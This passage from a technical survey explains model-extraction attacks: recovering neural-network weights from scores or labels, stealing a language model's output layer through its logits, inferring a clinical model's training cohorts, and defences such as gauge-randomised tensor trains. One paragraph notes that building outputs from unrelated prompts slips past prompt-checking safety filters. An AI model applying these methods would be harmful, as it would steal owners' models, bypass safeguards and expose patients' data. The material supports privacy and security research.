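and an attacker who can compute $S$ from the scores but does not know the formula.

To find a kink, the attacker compares the logit's slopes at the two ends of a line segment. Along $x_2 = 1$, the logit is −6 at $x_1 = 0$ and falling by 2 per unit, while at $x_1 = 1$ it is −5 and rising by 4 per unit, so there must be a kink in between. If there is only one, it lies where the two straight pieces of the logit's graph meet when extended, at $x_1 = 0.5$ with a logit of −7. A query there returns −7. Any other answer would mean several kinks, and the attacker would split the segment and search each part.

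The attacker then takes a small step $\varepsilon$ from the kink $x$ in some direction $\Delta$, and an equal step back, and computes

$$\frac{S(x + \varepsilon\Delta) + S(x - \varepsilon\Delta) - 2S(x)}{\varepsilon}$$

This is the change of slope across the kink. Neurons that do not switch there cancel out, because their contributions to the two steps are equal and opposite. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the queries around (0.5, 1) give:

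| Direction $\Delta$ | Logit one step forward | Logit one step back | Change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −6.6 | −6.8 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | −7.6 | −6.1 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | −7.5 | −6.2 | 3 |

*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) explains that the change of slope is the absolute value of the neuron's weights applied to $\Delta$, times a constant that is the same in every direction. The first two rows therefore show that one weight is twice as large as the other in absolute value. If the weights had the same sign, their effects would add in the diagonal direction and the third row would show 9. It shows 3, so the signs are opposite and the weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. The bias follows from the position of the kink, where the neuron's total input is zero: $2 \times 0.5 - 1 + \text{bias} = 0$, so the bias is 0.

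The scale stays unknown, but this doesn't matter, because the neuron's output weight can make up for it.

### Which side is on

A neuron's kink does not show on which side the neuron is active. For example, $\max(0, 2x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - 2x_1)$ have the same kink and the same change of slope, because they differ only by the linear function $2x_1 - x_2$.

To settle this, the attacker looks for a direction that changes the input to this neuron and no other. The attacker finds the second neuron's weights from its own kinks. Its input depends on $x_1 + 3x_2$, so moving in the direction (3, −1) does not change it. From the kink at (0.5, 1), a step to (0.8, 0.9) raises the logit from −7 to −4.9, while the opposite step, to (0.2, 1.1), leaves it at −7. A ReLU neuron outputs zero everywhere on its inactive side, so this neuron must be active on the side where the logit changed, which is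 where $2x_1$ exceeds $x_2$.

A direction that moves only the chosen neuron may not exist if the layer has more neurons than independent signals reaching it. The attacker then picks a direction that moves the chosen neuron much more than the others, compares the change in output on the two sides of a kink, and takes a vote on the neuron's sign over many kinks. In a layer of $d$ neurons, each of the others moves roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ as much as the target, according to Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*. The vote is sometimes wrong, and one wrong sign usually ruins the recovery of the next layer.

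Both tests rely on ReLU outputting zero for negative inputs. PReLU, a variant, multiplies them by a learned slope instead, so the exact test fails and the vote becomes less reliable. Chen and colleagues still recovered PReLU networks by working out each neuron's sign and slope together. They succeeded whether the network returned raw outputs or only the probabilities of the few most likely classes.

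### From one layer to the next

Once the attacker has recovered the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and treat the remaining layers as a smaller network. A second-layer neuron switches on or off along a surface that bends wherever a first-layer neuron switches, but the surface is flat when plotted against the first layer's outputs. The attacker can therefore measure changes of slope as before and solve for the second-layer weights, though they can only change the hidden values by changing the original inputs.

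A first-layer neuron that is off at a given kink outputs zero, so that kink does not reveal the weight applied to its output. The attacker therefore has to combine several kinks. For example, one might give the weights (2, 4, ?, 6) and another (1, 2, 5, ?). The first two entries are in the same ratio, so both kinks probably belong to the same second-layer neuron, in which case its weights are (1, 2, 5, 3) up to scale.

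The output layer has no ReLU, so the attacker can solve for its weights with linear equations, using query answers already collected. The order and scale chosen for the neurons in each hidden layer carry over into the next layer's weights, and the output layer compensates for any remaining differences. The recovered network is equivalent to the original, though its neurons may be ordered and scaled differently.

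### From three hidden layers to eight

In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov treated extraction as codebreaking. A neural network, like a block cipher, alternates linear steps with simple non-linear ones, and its weights correspond to the secret key. They extracted a network with 100,000 parameters, trained on MNIST digits, using about three million queries and less than an hour of computing. However, the time needed to find the signs of the weights grew exponentially with the number of neurons, and they did not try networks with more than three hidden layers.

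In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues introduced the voting method, which removed most of the exponential computation. They reported results for a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, or 1.2 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. But they started with every weight already known up to sign, and finding those weights turned out to be the harder part. When Foerster and colleagues ran the whole attack on a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, they had recovered only six of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer after 36 hours.

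Liu and colleagues found two reasons for this. The first is that an early layer with only two active neurons passes on only two independent signals, however many neurons are active in later layers. A kink in a later layer may then give too few equations for a unique solution. In a test on the fourth layer of one network, only about 6% of the kinks gave a unique solution. Liu and colleagues instead kept all the possible solutions for each kink and looked for solutions shared by pairs of kinks, which let them use at least 90% of the kinks.

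The second reason is that kinks from deeper layers can combine to look like a neuron in the layer under attack. To find these false neurons, Liu and colleagues extended the flat surface of each candidate and queried the network to check whether the kink still followed it. If the kink bends away, it has crossed a neuron that the attacker hasn't extracted yet, so it must belong to a deeper layer.

With these changes, the attack extracted networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each from raw outputs alone. The copies' outputs were within 0.04% of the originals' on about three-quarters of the input space. With 16 neurons per layer, the attack failed at the seventh layer.

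The attack recovered 99.9% of the CIFAR-10 network's weights, counting only weights that can affect the output. This figure overstates the attack's success because nearly all the weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to extract. In most of the later layers, the attack missed between 5% and 10% of the weights. About 27% of inputs depended on at least one missing weight.

### Attacks that see only labels

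A kink also bends the decision boundary. Suppose the example network's label changes at a logit of −7. The boundary follows the line $x_1 + 3x_2 = 3.5$ to the left of (0.5, 1). The first neuron switches on at that point, and the boundary turns onto the line $4x_1 - 9x_2 = -7$. An attacker who sees only labels can trace the boundary by binary search and find the turn.

A single bend in the decision boundary reveals less than a single change in the logit's slope, because labels do not show how steeply the logit changes. With three inputs, the boundary consists of flat pieces that meet along straight lines, and each line lies in the plane where some neuron switches. Many planes contain any one line, but two different lines from the same neuron determine its plane, and so its weights up to scale. The same geometry extends to more inputs.

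Chen and colleagues published the first attack on deep networks from labels alone in 2024, but it took exponential time. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues soon reduced this to polynomial time in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024). To find a neuron's sign, they walked along the decision boundary in both directions from a bend and measured the distance to where a neuron in a later layer switched. This distance tends to be shorter on the side where the first neuron is active. The comparison takes 100 to 1,000 bends per neuron, and on trained networks they made it by reading the network's internal state. They later ran the full attack from labels alone, but only on an artificial network whose weights were constructed to make the signs easier to find.

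Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, were the first to extract trained deep networks from labels alone. Their sign test needs no new queries. A neuron's weights contribute to the direction of the decision boundary only on the active side of a bend, so the match between the weights and that direction varies more from bend to bend on that side. About 50 bends are enough to show the difference. On a network with five layers of 128 neurons, this test got 506 of 510 signs right, while the walking method got 337 right from the same bends. Both tests were given exact values for everything else, which a real attacker would not have.

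The table compares the attacks that used nothing but queries:

| Attack | Answers | Network | Queries | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues (2020) | Raw outputs | MNIST, 100,000 parameters | 3 million | Under 1 hour | Extracted |
| Liu and colleagues | Raw outputs | MNIST, 8 layers of 8 | 300 million | 1.8 hours | No missing weights on 75% of inputs |
| Liu and colleagues | Raw outputs | CIFAR-10, 8 layers of 8 | 930 million | 19.5 hours | No missing weights on 73% of inputs |
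| Liu and colleagues | Raw outputs | MNIST, 8 layers of 16 | 590 million | Over 8 hours | Stopped at layer 7 |
| Ito and colleagues | Labels | MNIST, 4 layers of 16 | 5.3 billion | 2 minutes, after collecting bends | Same label on 98.5% of inputs |
| Ito and colleagues | Labels | MNIST, 6 layers of 16 | 106 billion | Over 1 hour, after collecting bends | Same label on 99.9% of inputs |

The label attacks use almost all their queries to collect bends. Each bend takes about 265,000 queries because the attacker has to search along each of the 784 pixels on both sides of it. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) makes a later step, sorting the bends by neuron, several orders of magnitude faster, but it doesn't reduce the number of queries needed to collect them.

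These researchers queried networks on their own computers, where queries are nearly free. At Amazon's old rate of a hundredth of a cent per prediction, and assuming ten answers a second, the 2020 attack would cost $300 and take about three days. Extracting eight layers of eight neurons from MNIST outputs would cost $30,000 and take about eleven months, and the smaller label attack would cost $530,000 and take about 17 years. A service that answered many queries at once would shorten these times but not reduce the price.

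The agreement figures for the label attacks may also not carry over to pictures of digits, because Ito and colleagues tested on random noise. They recovered very accurate weights for every neuron that was active on more than 1% of the noise inputs, but a neuron that noise rarely activates might still matter for real digits.

### Where deep networks still resist

Some neurons rarely switch between on and off. An attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, because it contributes nothing. If a neuron is always on, it has no kink to find but still feeds the next layer, so omitting it makes the weights recovered there wrong. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) trained 20-layer networks and identified the neuron least likely to switch in each layer. Its probability of switching fell exponentially with depth, so the number of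 queries needed to observe a switch grows exponentially.

A neuron that is always on behaves like a linear function, so its effect merges with the weights of the next layer. Their remedy recovers the combination from the kinks in that layer. The copy then matches the original as long as the neuron stays on.

Other weights cannot be recovered even though both neurons they connect switch on and off. If an earlier neuron is off at every kink the attacker can find for a later one, the weight between them has no effect at those kinks, although both neurons may be on elsewhere. In one of the MNIST networks that Liu and colleagues extracted, a single such weight affected 11% of the input space. Doubling the number of kinks from 3,000 to 6,000 raised the share of inputs with no missing weights only from 74.1% to 74.8%. In the wider MNIST network, which had no such weights, the same doubling raised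 the share from 71.4% to 79.5%. For both comparisons, the researchers supplied the correct weights of all earlier layers.

Limited precision is also an obstacle. The attacker's steps must be small enough not to cross another kink. In the example above, a step of 0.0001 would shrink the measured difference from 0.6 to 0.0006, and a logit rounded to three decimals would not show it. Small errors in one layer also make the equations for the next layer less accurate. The attacks in the table therefore assume that the network computes with high precision, typically 64 bits, but many deployed networks use 32 or 16. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, recover some of the lost accuracy by using every output instead of one. In a network with ten classes, a neuron's kink changes the slope of all ten logits in the same proportions, so each query gives ten noisy measurements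 of the same weights. The benefit was clearest at 32 bits. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026) still judged the polynomial-time attacks inapplicable to its larger, 16-bit image networks.

Most attacks also assume that the attacker knows the network's layout. Attackers may no longer need this knowledge for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, noticed that each recovered neuron has non-zero weights only for the patch of the image it takes as input. The size and spacing of these patches reveal the filter's size and how far it moves at each step. They recovered the layout correctly for every network they tested, whether they had access to raw outputs or only labels.

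Claims about larger networks often depend on inside information. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) attacked two CIFAR-10 classifiers using gradients, hidden values and some of the true weights. Even after they trained the reconstructions on the original classifiers' labels, the reconstructions agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of inputs. On small synthetic networks, agreement was about 99% or higher. When they withheld the true weights from the sign search, it was less accurate, but agreement stayed high. Agreement on labels is therefore poor evidence that an attacker has recovered the weights.

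The type of activation also affected recovery. Leaky ReLU passes on a small fixed fraction of any negative input, so negative inputs still affect the neuron's output. In the largest of their synthetic networks, Biswas and colleagues recovered 51 to 57 neurons in the deepest hidden layer with leaky ReLU and none with ordinary ReLU. The advantage did not hold for every network or every layer.

The networks in the immunotherapy study have two hidden layers of 19 neurons, so they are shallower than the eight-layer networks that have been attacked. If they use ReLU and return precise scores for any input, extraction should be feasible. A clinical form would make it harder, because only four of the 21 inputs are continuous and the form would reject fractional values for inputs such as cancer type. An attacker could look for kinks along the four continuous inputs, then switch an on-off input and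 measure how far each kink moves, which gives the weight of that input relative to the others. With 19 neurons in the first layer, it could be hard to tell which kink moved where. The published attacks assume the attacker can choose any input, so they do not show how well this would work.

### The output layer of a language model

A large language model is also a classifier. Given some text, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or part of a word) as a candidate to come next. There may be 100,000 tokens, but the model computes all their logits from a much shorter list of numbers, its last hidden vector. If this vector $h$ has $d$ entries, the output layer is a matrix $W$ with $d$ columns and one row per token, and the logits are

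$$\ell = Wh$$

Every list of logits is therefore a combination of the same $d$ columns. Suppose a model has four tokens and a hidden width of 2, and three prompts give these logits:

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The third column is the second minus the first. Columns from further prompts would also be combinations of the first two, so the attacker concludes that the width is 2. For a real model, the attacker collects logits for more prompts than the largest plausible width and applies a singular value decomposition. The width is the number of singular values clearly larger than rounding error.

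The first two columns also reveal the output layer, up to an invertible matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 4 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The four-row matrix on the right is $W$, and the columns of the small matrix are the hidden vectors for the first two prompts. The attacker sees only their product. For any invertible matrix $G$, an output layer $WG$ with hidden vectors $G^{-1}h$ would give the same logits. This leaves more undetermined than the order and scale of neurons in a ReLU layer, because no ReLU comes between the last hidden vector and the logits.

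Interfaces usually report probabilities rather than logits. For each prompt, the log probabilities differ from the logits by a constant, and subtracting the average log probability over all tokens removes it.

Researchers knew about this limit for years before anyone used it for extraction. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) recounts how they called it the softmax bottleneck and studied how it restricts a model's predictions. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues used it against commercial services in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. For less than $20, they recovered the output layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. The interface showed probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but users could raise any token's logit, so the researchers could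 bring each token into the list in turn. OpenAI and Google made the attack harder by restricting what their interfaces reveal, but the logits still have the same low rank.

### Learning a language model from its logits

Golowich and colleagues looked for low-rank structure in predictions beyond the next token. They built tables with a row for each opening text and a column for each pair of a continuation and a possible next token. The width of the last hidden vector does not limit the rank of such a table, because the model processes the opening and the continuation together in a non-linear way. Still, low-rank tables approximated the real ones well for all the language models they tested, and enlarging the tables barely changed the quality of the approximation. The low-rank structure was absent at the start of training but appeared early on.

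Low rank means the row for one prompt is roughly a weighted sum of the rows for others. Golowich and colleagues wrote a target prompt as a combination of unrelated prompts, some of them strings of random tokens. They generated a continuation of the target by querying the model only on the unrelated prompts and combining the logits. The text was coherent, and its token probabilities were closer to the model's own than those of earlier training checkpoints were. A safety filter that checks prompts would have checked only the unrelated ones.

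*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that can learn any model with approximately low logit rank from its logits on texts the algorithm chooses. Samples of the model's text would not be enough in general, because even a model of rank 2 can encode a noisy parity problem, which researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve from random samples.

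The result is closely related to a tensor train. A model with logit rank $d$ is equivalent to one that keeps $d$ numbers and, at each token, multiplies them by a matrix that depends on the token and its position. Its logits are therefore a product of matrices, with one tensor-train core for each position. Such a copy imitates the original's text but contains none of its internal weights.

Golowich and colleagues tried a simplified version on a small model trained on children's stories. At rank 4,000, the copy produced readable but odd sentences, such as one about an upset baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

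Their guarantee does not yet cover real language models. It requires the approximation error to shrink like a large power of $1/d$ as the rank $d$ grows. In a language model with about a billion parameters, they found that the error shrank only like about $1/d^{0.1}$. At that rate, halving the error requires increasing the rank roughly a thousandfold.

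## From recovered coefficients to the training data: the LORIS case

An attacker who has recovered a model's coefficients can compare them with those that training on other groups of patients would produce. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues tried this on LORIS to see whether they could tell which of six patient cohorts its developers had used. They then repeated the attack on thousands of models they had trained themselves.

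### The six cohorts

All the patients in the six cohorts had cancer and received immune checkpoint inhibitors, and their de-identified data are public.

| Cohort | Patients | Where treated | Cancer types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho1 | 964 | Memorial Sloan Kettering, 2015–2017 | 16 |
| Cho2 | 515 | Memorial Sloan Kettering, 2018 | 16 |
| MSK1 | 453 | Memorial Sloan Kettering | 15 |
| Shim | 198 | South Korea | Non-small-cell lung cancer only |
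| MSK2 | 104 | Memorial Sloan Kettering | Central nervous system tumours and cancers of unknown origin |
| Kato | 35 | University of California San Diego | 8 |

Cho1 and Cho2 are two parts of one dataset. Chang and colleagues split it by year of treatment, trained LORIS on Cho1 and kept Cho2 for testing.

A single coefficient narrows the list of six cohorts. The LORIS formula has a coefficient of −0.052 for ovarian cancer. In a training set without ovarian cancer patients, that input is always zero, so the fitting procedure leaves its coefficient at zero. Only Cho1 and Cho2 include patients with ovarian cancer, so if the developers used only cohorts on the list, they must have used Cho1, Cho2 or both. Deciding between these options requires a closer comparison of all the coefficients.

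### The shadow-model attack

An attacker who has the six cohorts and knows roughly how the developers trained the model can train shadow models on each of the 63 possible combinations of cohorts. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues trained 100 models for each combination and each choice of settings. This produced 56,700 logistic regression models, with nine settings that varied the strength and type of the penalty on large coefficients, and 6,300 neural networks, with one setting.

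Each shadow model is one training example for a second classifier, a small neural network that predicts which cohorts a model was trained on. With label-only or score access, the input is the model's predictions for a fixed set of 100 patients drawn at random from all six cohorts. With parameter access, the input is the model's full list of parameters. The second classifier has six outputs, each giving the probability that a particular cohort was in the training set.

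The researchers graded the attacks by their Hamming score, the share of these yes-or-no guesses that are correct, where 0.5 is chance. If a model was trained on Cho1 and Shim but the attack names only Cho1, the attack is right about five of the six cohorts and scores 0.83.

### The attack on the public model

Pareja Monturiol and colleagues attacked LORIS twice, once with the coefficients its developers had published and once with coefficients they rebuilt from the web calculator.

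The calculator displays a rounded probability of response, not the model's score, so the attackers had to convert each probability back into an approximate score before they could apply the logit equations. The two numbers differ because Chang and colleagues gave responders and non-responders equal weight in training, although only about 28% of the patients in their main dataset responded. This makes the scores higher than the real response rates. A score of 0.70, for example, corresponds to a response probability of about 50%.

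The table gives the probability that the second classifier assigned to each cohort:

| Coefficients | Cho1 | Cho2 | MSK1 | MSK2 | Shim | Kato |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1.0000 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Rebuilt from the web page | 0.9944 | 0.8138 | 0.0440 | 0.0173 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |

Both attacks identify Cho1, the true training cohort. The rebuilt coefficients also point to Cho2, which the developers did not train on. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the two cohorts. If the patients are similar, adding Cho2 to the training set changes the coefficients only slightly, and errors in the rebuilt coefficients can hide the difference. The attack still ruled out MSK1, which comes from the same hospital, possibly because its mix of patients is different. About 30% of MSK1 patients had kidney cancer, compared with 6%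 in Cho1 and Cho2 together.

The value of 0.8138 for Cho2 also shows that these probabilities are unreliable when the coefficients contain errors. With a cut-off of 0.5, the attack on the web page classifies five of the six cohorts correctly. It targets only one model, whose training cohort anyone could look up, so it is weak evidence of how often the method would succeed on other models.

### Results on unprotected models

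The researchers ran a much larger test on their own models. They trained some logistic regressions in a single run on a random 80% of the patients. For others, they followed the LORIS developers in averaging the coefficients over many runs, using 20 repetitions of threefold cross-validation. Each repetition divides the patients into three parts and trains three models, each with a different part left out, so an averaged model combines 60 runs. They trained each neural network in a single run.

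| Model | Label-only access | Score access | Parameter access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, single run | 0.818 | 0.913 | 0.933 |
| Logistic regression, averaged | 0.915 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Neural network | 0.738 | 0.861 | 0.634 |

With the parameters of an averaged model, the attack made about one mistake in 10,000 guesses.

For logistic regression, the gap between scores and parameters comes from how the attack was designed. An attacker who gets precise scores can solve for the coefficients and then use the parameter attack. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues therefore describe access to scores and access to parameters as equivalent for these models. The label attack's results probably understate the risk too, because the attack uses only 100 randomly chosen patients. An attacker who can choose inputs could search for the decision boundary and recover the ratios of the coefficients,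 which might identify the cohorts more reliably.

The overall scores also hide large differences between cohorts. These are the results for single-run models:

| Cohort (patients) | Logistic regression: labels | Scores | Parameters | Neural network: labels | Scores | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho1 (964) | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Cho2 (515) | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
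| MSK1 (453) | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Shim (198) | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| MSK2 (104) | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Kato (35) | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Larger cohorts are generally easier to identify because they influence the model more. MSK2 is an exception in logistic regression, where scores and parameters reveal it more often than Shim, a cohort almost twice its size. This is probably because the model has inputs for sixteen cancer types but none for the two in MSK2, so adding these patients shifts the intercept relative to the cancer-type constants, which is easy to see in the coefficients.

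### Why averaging increases leakage

Each training run leaves out a random fifth of the patients, so the coefficients vary from run to run. This variation partly hides the effect of adding a cohort. Averaging the coefficients across runs removes most of the variation but keeps the cohort's effect.

Suppose the coefficient for albumin averages 0.54 when a cohort is in the training set and 0.52 when it is not. Between single runs, it varies with a standard deviation of 0.03. An attacker who guesses that the cohort is present whenever the coefficient exceeds 0.53 will be right 63% of the time. If the developers average 60 independent runs, the standard deviation falls to about 0.004, and the same rule is right more than 99% of the time. Runs within one cross-validation are not fully independent, so the real reduction will differ somewhat. LORIS averages 10,000 runs, so very little random variation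 remains.

*Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble* (2021) describes a similar effect in image classifiers. Averaging several networks' confidence scores makes it easier to tell which images were in the training set.

In the immunotherapy study, averaging brought almost no benefit. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen responder scores higher than a randomly chosen non-responder. On each of the six cohorts, the averaged models' median AUC was within 0.01 of the single-run models' median. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues therefore advise developers to use cross-validation to choose a model but not to publish averaged coefficients.

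This advice may not help a developer who replaces the average with one model fitted to all the patients. The single-run models in the study are protected partly because a random fifth of the patients was left out. A penalised logistic regression fitted to a fixed set of patients normally has only one solution, so a model trained on everyone would have almost no random variation and could be as easy to identify as an average. The researchers did not test this.

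### Why the neural networks' parameters revealed less

As the first section explained, the neural networks' low result of 0.634 for parameter access reflects a weak attack, because anyone with the parameters can also compute the scores. One obstacle for the second classifier is the order of the neurons. Training starts from random weights, so a neuron in one network may have its counterpart in a different position in the next, or have none at all. *Lessons Learned* (2022) explains that a classifier reading the weights in their stored order has to find patterns despite this shuffling. In the two-neuron example from the first section, swapping the neurons turned the parameters (2, −1, 1, 3, 3, −2) into (1, 3, 2, −1, −2, 3), and no entries match when the lists are compared position by position. Logistic regression doesn't have this problem, because the albumin coefficient is always in the same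 place.

Stronger attacks ignore the order of the neurons. One method, by Ganju and colleagues, processes every neuron in a layer in the same way and adds up the results, so swapping neurons makes no difference. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) calls this method the state of the art for inferring properties of training data from parameters, but notes that the method needed 800 shadow models for each of the two kinds of training data being compared.

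A simpler method is to sort the weights by value before reading them. Sorting turns both lists above into (−2, −1, 1, 2, 3, 3). *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) used this method to detect networks with hidden malicious behaviour. Sorting greatly improved detection for networks trained from random weights, where the detector could otherwise do little better than random guessing.

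The attack on the immunotherapy networks used neither method. These networks may also have another symmetry that sorting does not remove. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues took their settings from Chang and colleagues, whose best two-layer network used the activation function tanh. In a tanh network, reversing the signs of a neuron's bias and of all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged. A better attack on the parameters would have to allow for this symmetry as well, or run the network and use its outputs.

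### Detecting a cohort of 35 patients

In a separate test, Pareja Monturiol and colleagues compared models trained on Cho1 alone with models trained on Cho1 and Kato together. The 35 Kato patients make up only 3.5% of the combined training set. The table shows how often the attack was right about whether they were included:

| Model | Label-only access | Score access | Parameter access |
|---|---|---|---|
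| Logistic regression, single run | 0.598 | 0.622 | 0.714 |
| Logistic regression, averaged | 0.507 | 0.918 | 1.000 |
| Neural network | 0.525 | 0.540 | 0.525 |

Using the parameters, the attack detected the cohort in 71% of cases for single-run models and in every case for averaged ones. Labels revealed almost nothing about the averaged models, probably because adding 35 patients moves the decision boundary so slightly that hardly any of the 100 test patients get a different label. The test patients' scores do change, and the attack reached 92% accuracy using them.

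The neural networks' results are close to chance, but the parameter attack on them is weak. Random starting weights may also hide a small cohort's effect on the scores, which a better attack might still find.

The Kato cohort is unusual in ways that could affect the result. All 35 patients had received earlier chemotherapy or targeted therapy, and the original study did not supply their albumin levels or neutrophil ratios, so Chang and colleagues used the averages from Cho1. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues needed the same inputs and presumably filled them in the same way. If so, the patients have identical values for three of the six inputs, and the attack may partly detect this artificial uniformity. A cohort of 35 with real measurements could be easier or harder to detect.

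### What the attacker has to know already

The attack can identify only cohorts on the attacker's list. The Galaxy Project's tutorial *Galaxy Tabular Learner* describes ten cohorts in the public LORIS data file. Three of the cohorts missing from the attacker's list also consist of immunotherapy patients. If someone trained a model on one of these, such as the Vanguri cohort of 246 lung cancer patients, the second classifier would have no output for it and might well pick Shim, the lung cancer cohort on the list.

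The tests also favour the attacker, because the target models were trained with the same procedure as the shadow models. Someone attacking an unfamiliar hospital's model might have data only from similar patients, not from the actual cohort, and would have to guess more about how the model was trained. All the results concern one prediction task with the same small set of inputs, so they don't show how well the attack works on data such as medical images.

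A correct guess about a cohort reveals something about a person only if the attacker can connect that person to the cohort. Even then, the guess may add little. Everyone in these six cohorts had cancer and received immunotherapy, so an attacker who knows that someone belongs to one of them already knows the diagnosis. The attack would matter more if a hospital had not disclosed that it shared its records, or if a model's training population had a sensitive characteristic that the cohort's own records did not show.

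The attack on LORIS disclosed nothing new, because Chang and colleagues had already named the training cohort in their article. They had considered what they could share, and left detailed gene mutation data out of the model because of ethical restrictions. They do not appear to have replied publicly to the attack.

### From cohorts to individual patients

Identifying a single patient usually relies on a model being slightly more confident about its training patients than about others. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) points out that small hospital datasets increase this risk, because models overfit them more easily. Chang and colleagues found almost no difference between LORIS's performance on training patients and on validation patients, which suggests that the average patient is hard to identify. The cohort attack can still succeed, because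 it relies on differences between groups and does not need overfitting.

A low average risk does not protect everyone. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, audited models trained on seven clinical datasets, including X-rays, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random subsets of the patients. They then compared the models' confidence about each record when it was in the training set and when it was not. If the logits of these confidence values have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$, the attack's AUC for that record is

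$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With means of 1.2 and 1.0 and standard deviations of 0.1, the AUC is 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. The formula also shows why averaging is risky for individuals: it shrinks the standard deviations without necessarily bringing the means closer together.

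In every dataset, Knolle and colleagues found a small group of highly vulnerable patients, although the attack's overall success was close to chance. Larger models exposed more people. On a set of skin images, the share of patients for whom the attack had an AUC of at least 0.95 rose from none for the smallest model to about one in ten for one of the largest. Patients from under-represented groups were often more exposed. In a mammography dataset, images with findings suspicious of cancer were almost thirteen times as common among the most vulnerable records as in the dataset overall.

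These models had about 1.5 million parameters or more, so the figures do not apply to a logistic regression with 22. But the same audit would take little compute for a model like LORIS, whose owner could train 200 logistic regressions on random halves of the 964 patients and calculate the AUC for each patient. It would also be worth checking how many members the attack identifies when it may wrongly flag only 1% of non-members, the standard that *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) applies to models of heart recordings. The Hamming score does not measure this, because it counts wrongly flagged non-members and missed members equally.

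## Randomising the internal parameters: the method and what is proved

Many sets of cores give the same tensor train, so an owner can choose which set to publish. If that choice depends only on the tensor train's outputs, the cores reveal nothing about the training data that the outputs do not. Pozas-Kerstjens, Hernández-Santana and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Privacy-preserving machine learning with tensor networks* and gave a rule for making the choice. Random scrambling on its own does not always meet the condition, and the scrambling that Pareja Monturiol and colleagues describe for their voice classifiers does not meet it.

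### Gauge transformations

A gauge transformation inserts an invertible matrix $Y$ and its inverse between two neighbouring cores, where they cancel out:

$$G_k(x_k)\,G_{k+1}(x_{k+1}) = \big(G_k(x_k)\,Y\big)\big(Y^{-1}G_{k+1}(x_{k+1})\big)$$

The owner can store the two brackets as new cores and repeat this at every link in the chain with a different matrix each time.

If $Y$ is a rotation, its inverse is its transpose. Here is the effect on the toy model's logit, $x_1 + 2x_2 - 1$, of the rotation

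$$Y = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Core | Input value | Entries before | Entries after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $x_1 = 0$ | (1, 0) | (0.6, −0.8) |
| First | $x_1 = 1$ | (1, 1) | (1.4, −0.2) |
| Second | $x_2 = 0$ | (−1, 1) | (0.2, 1.4) |
| Second | $x_2 = 1$ | (1, 1) | (1.4, −0.2) |

For the input (0, 0), the old cores give 1 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −1, and the new ones give 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 1.4 = −1. The other three outputs also agree.

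Physicists have shown that these are the only changes that preserve the function, as long as the tensor train's ranks are no larger than necessary. A clinical surrogate for a logistic regression has 21 links, and the matrix at each link has four free entries, for a total of 84. Subtracting these from the surrogate's 168 stored numbers leaves only 84 independent ones. An owner who knows all the equivalent sets of cores can pick one by a fixed rule.

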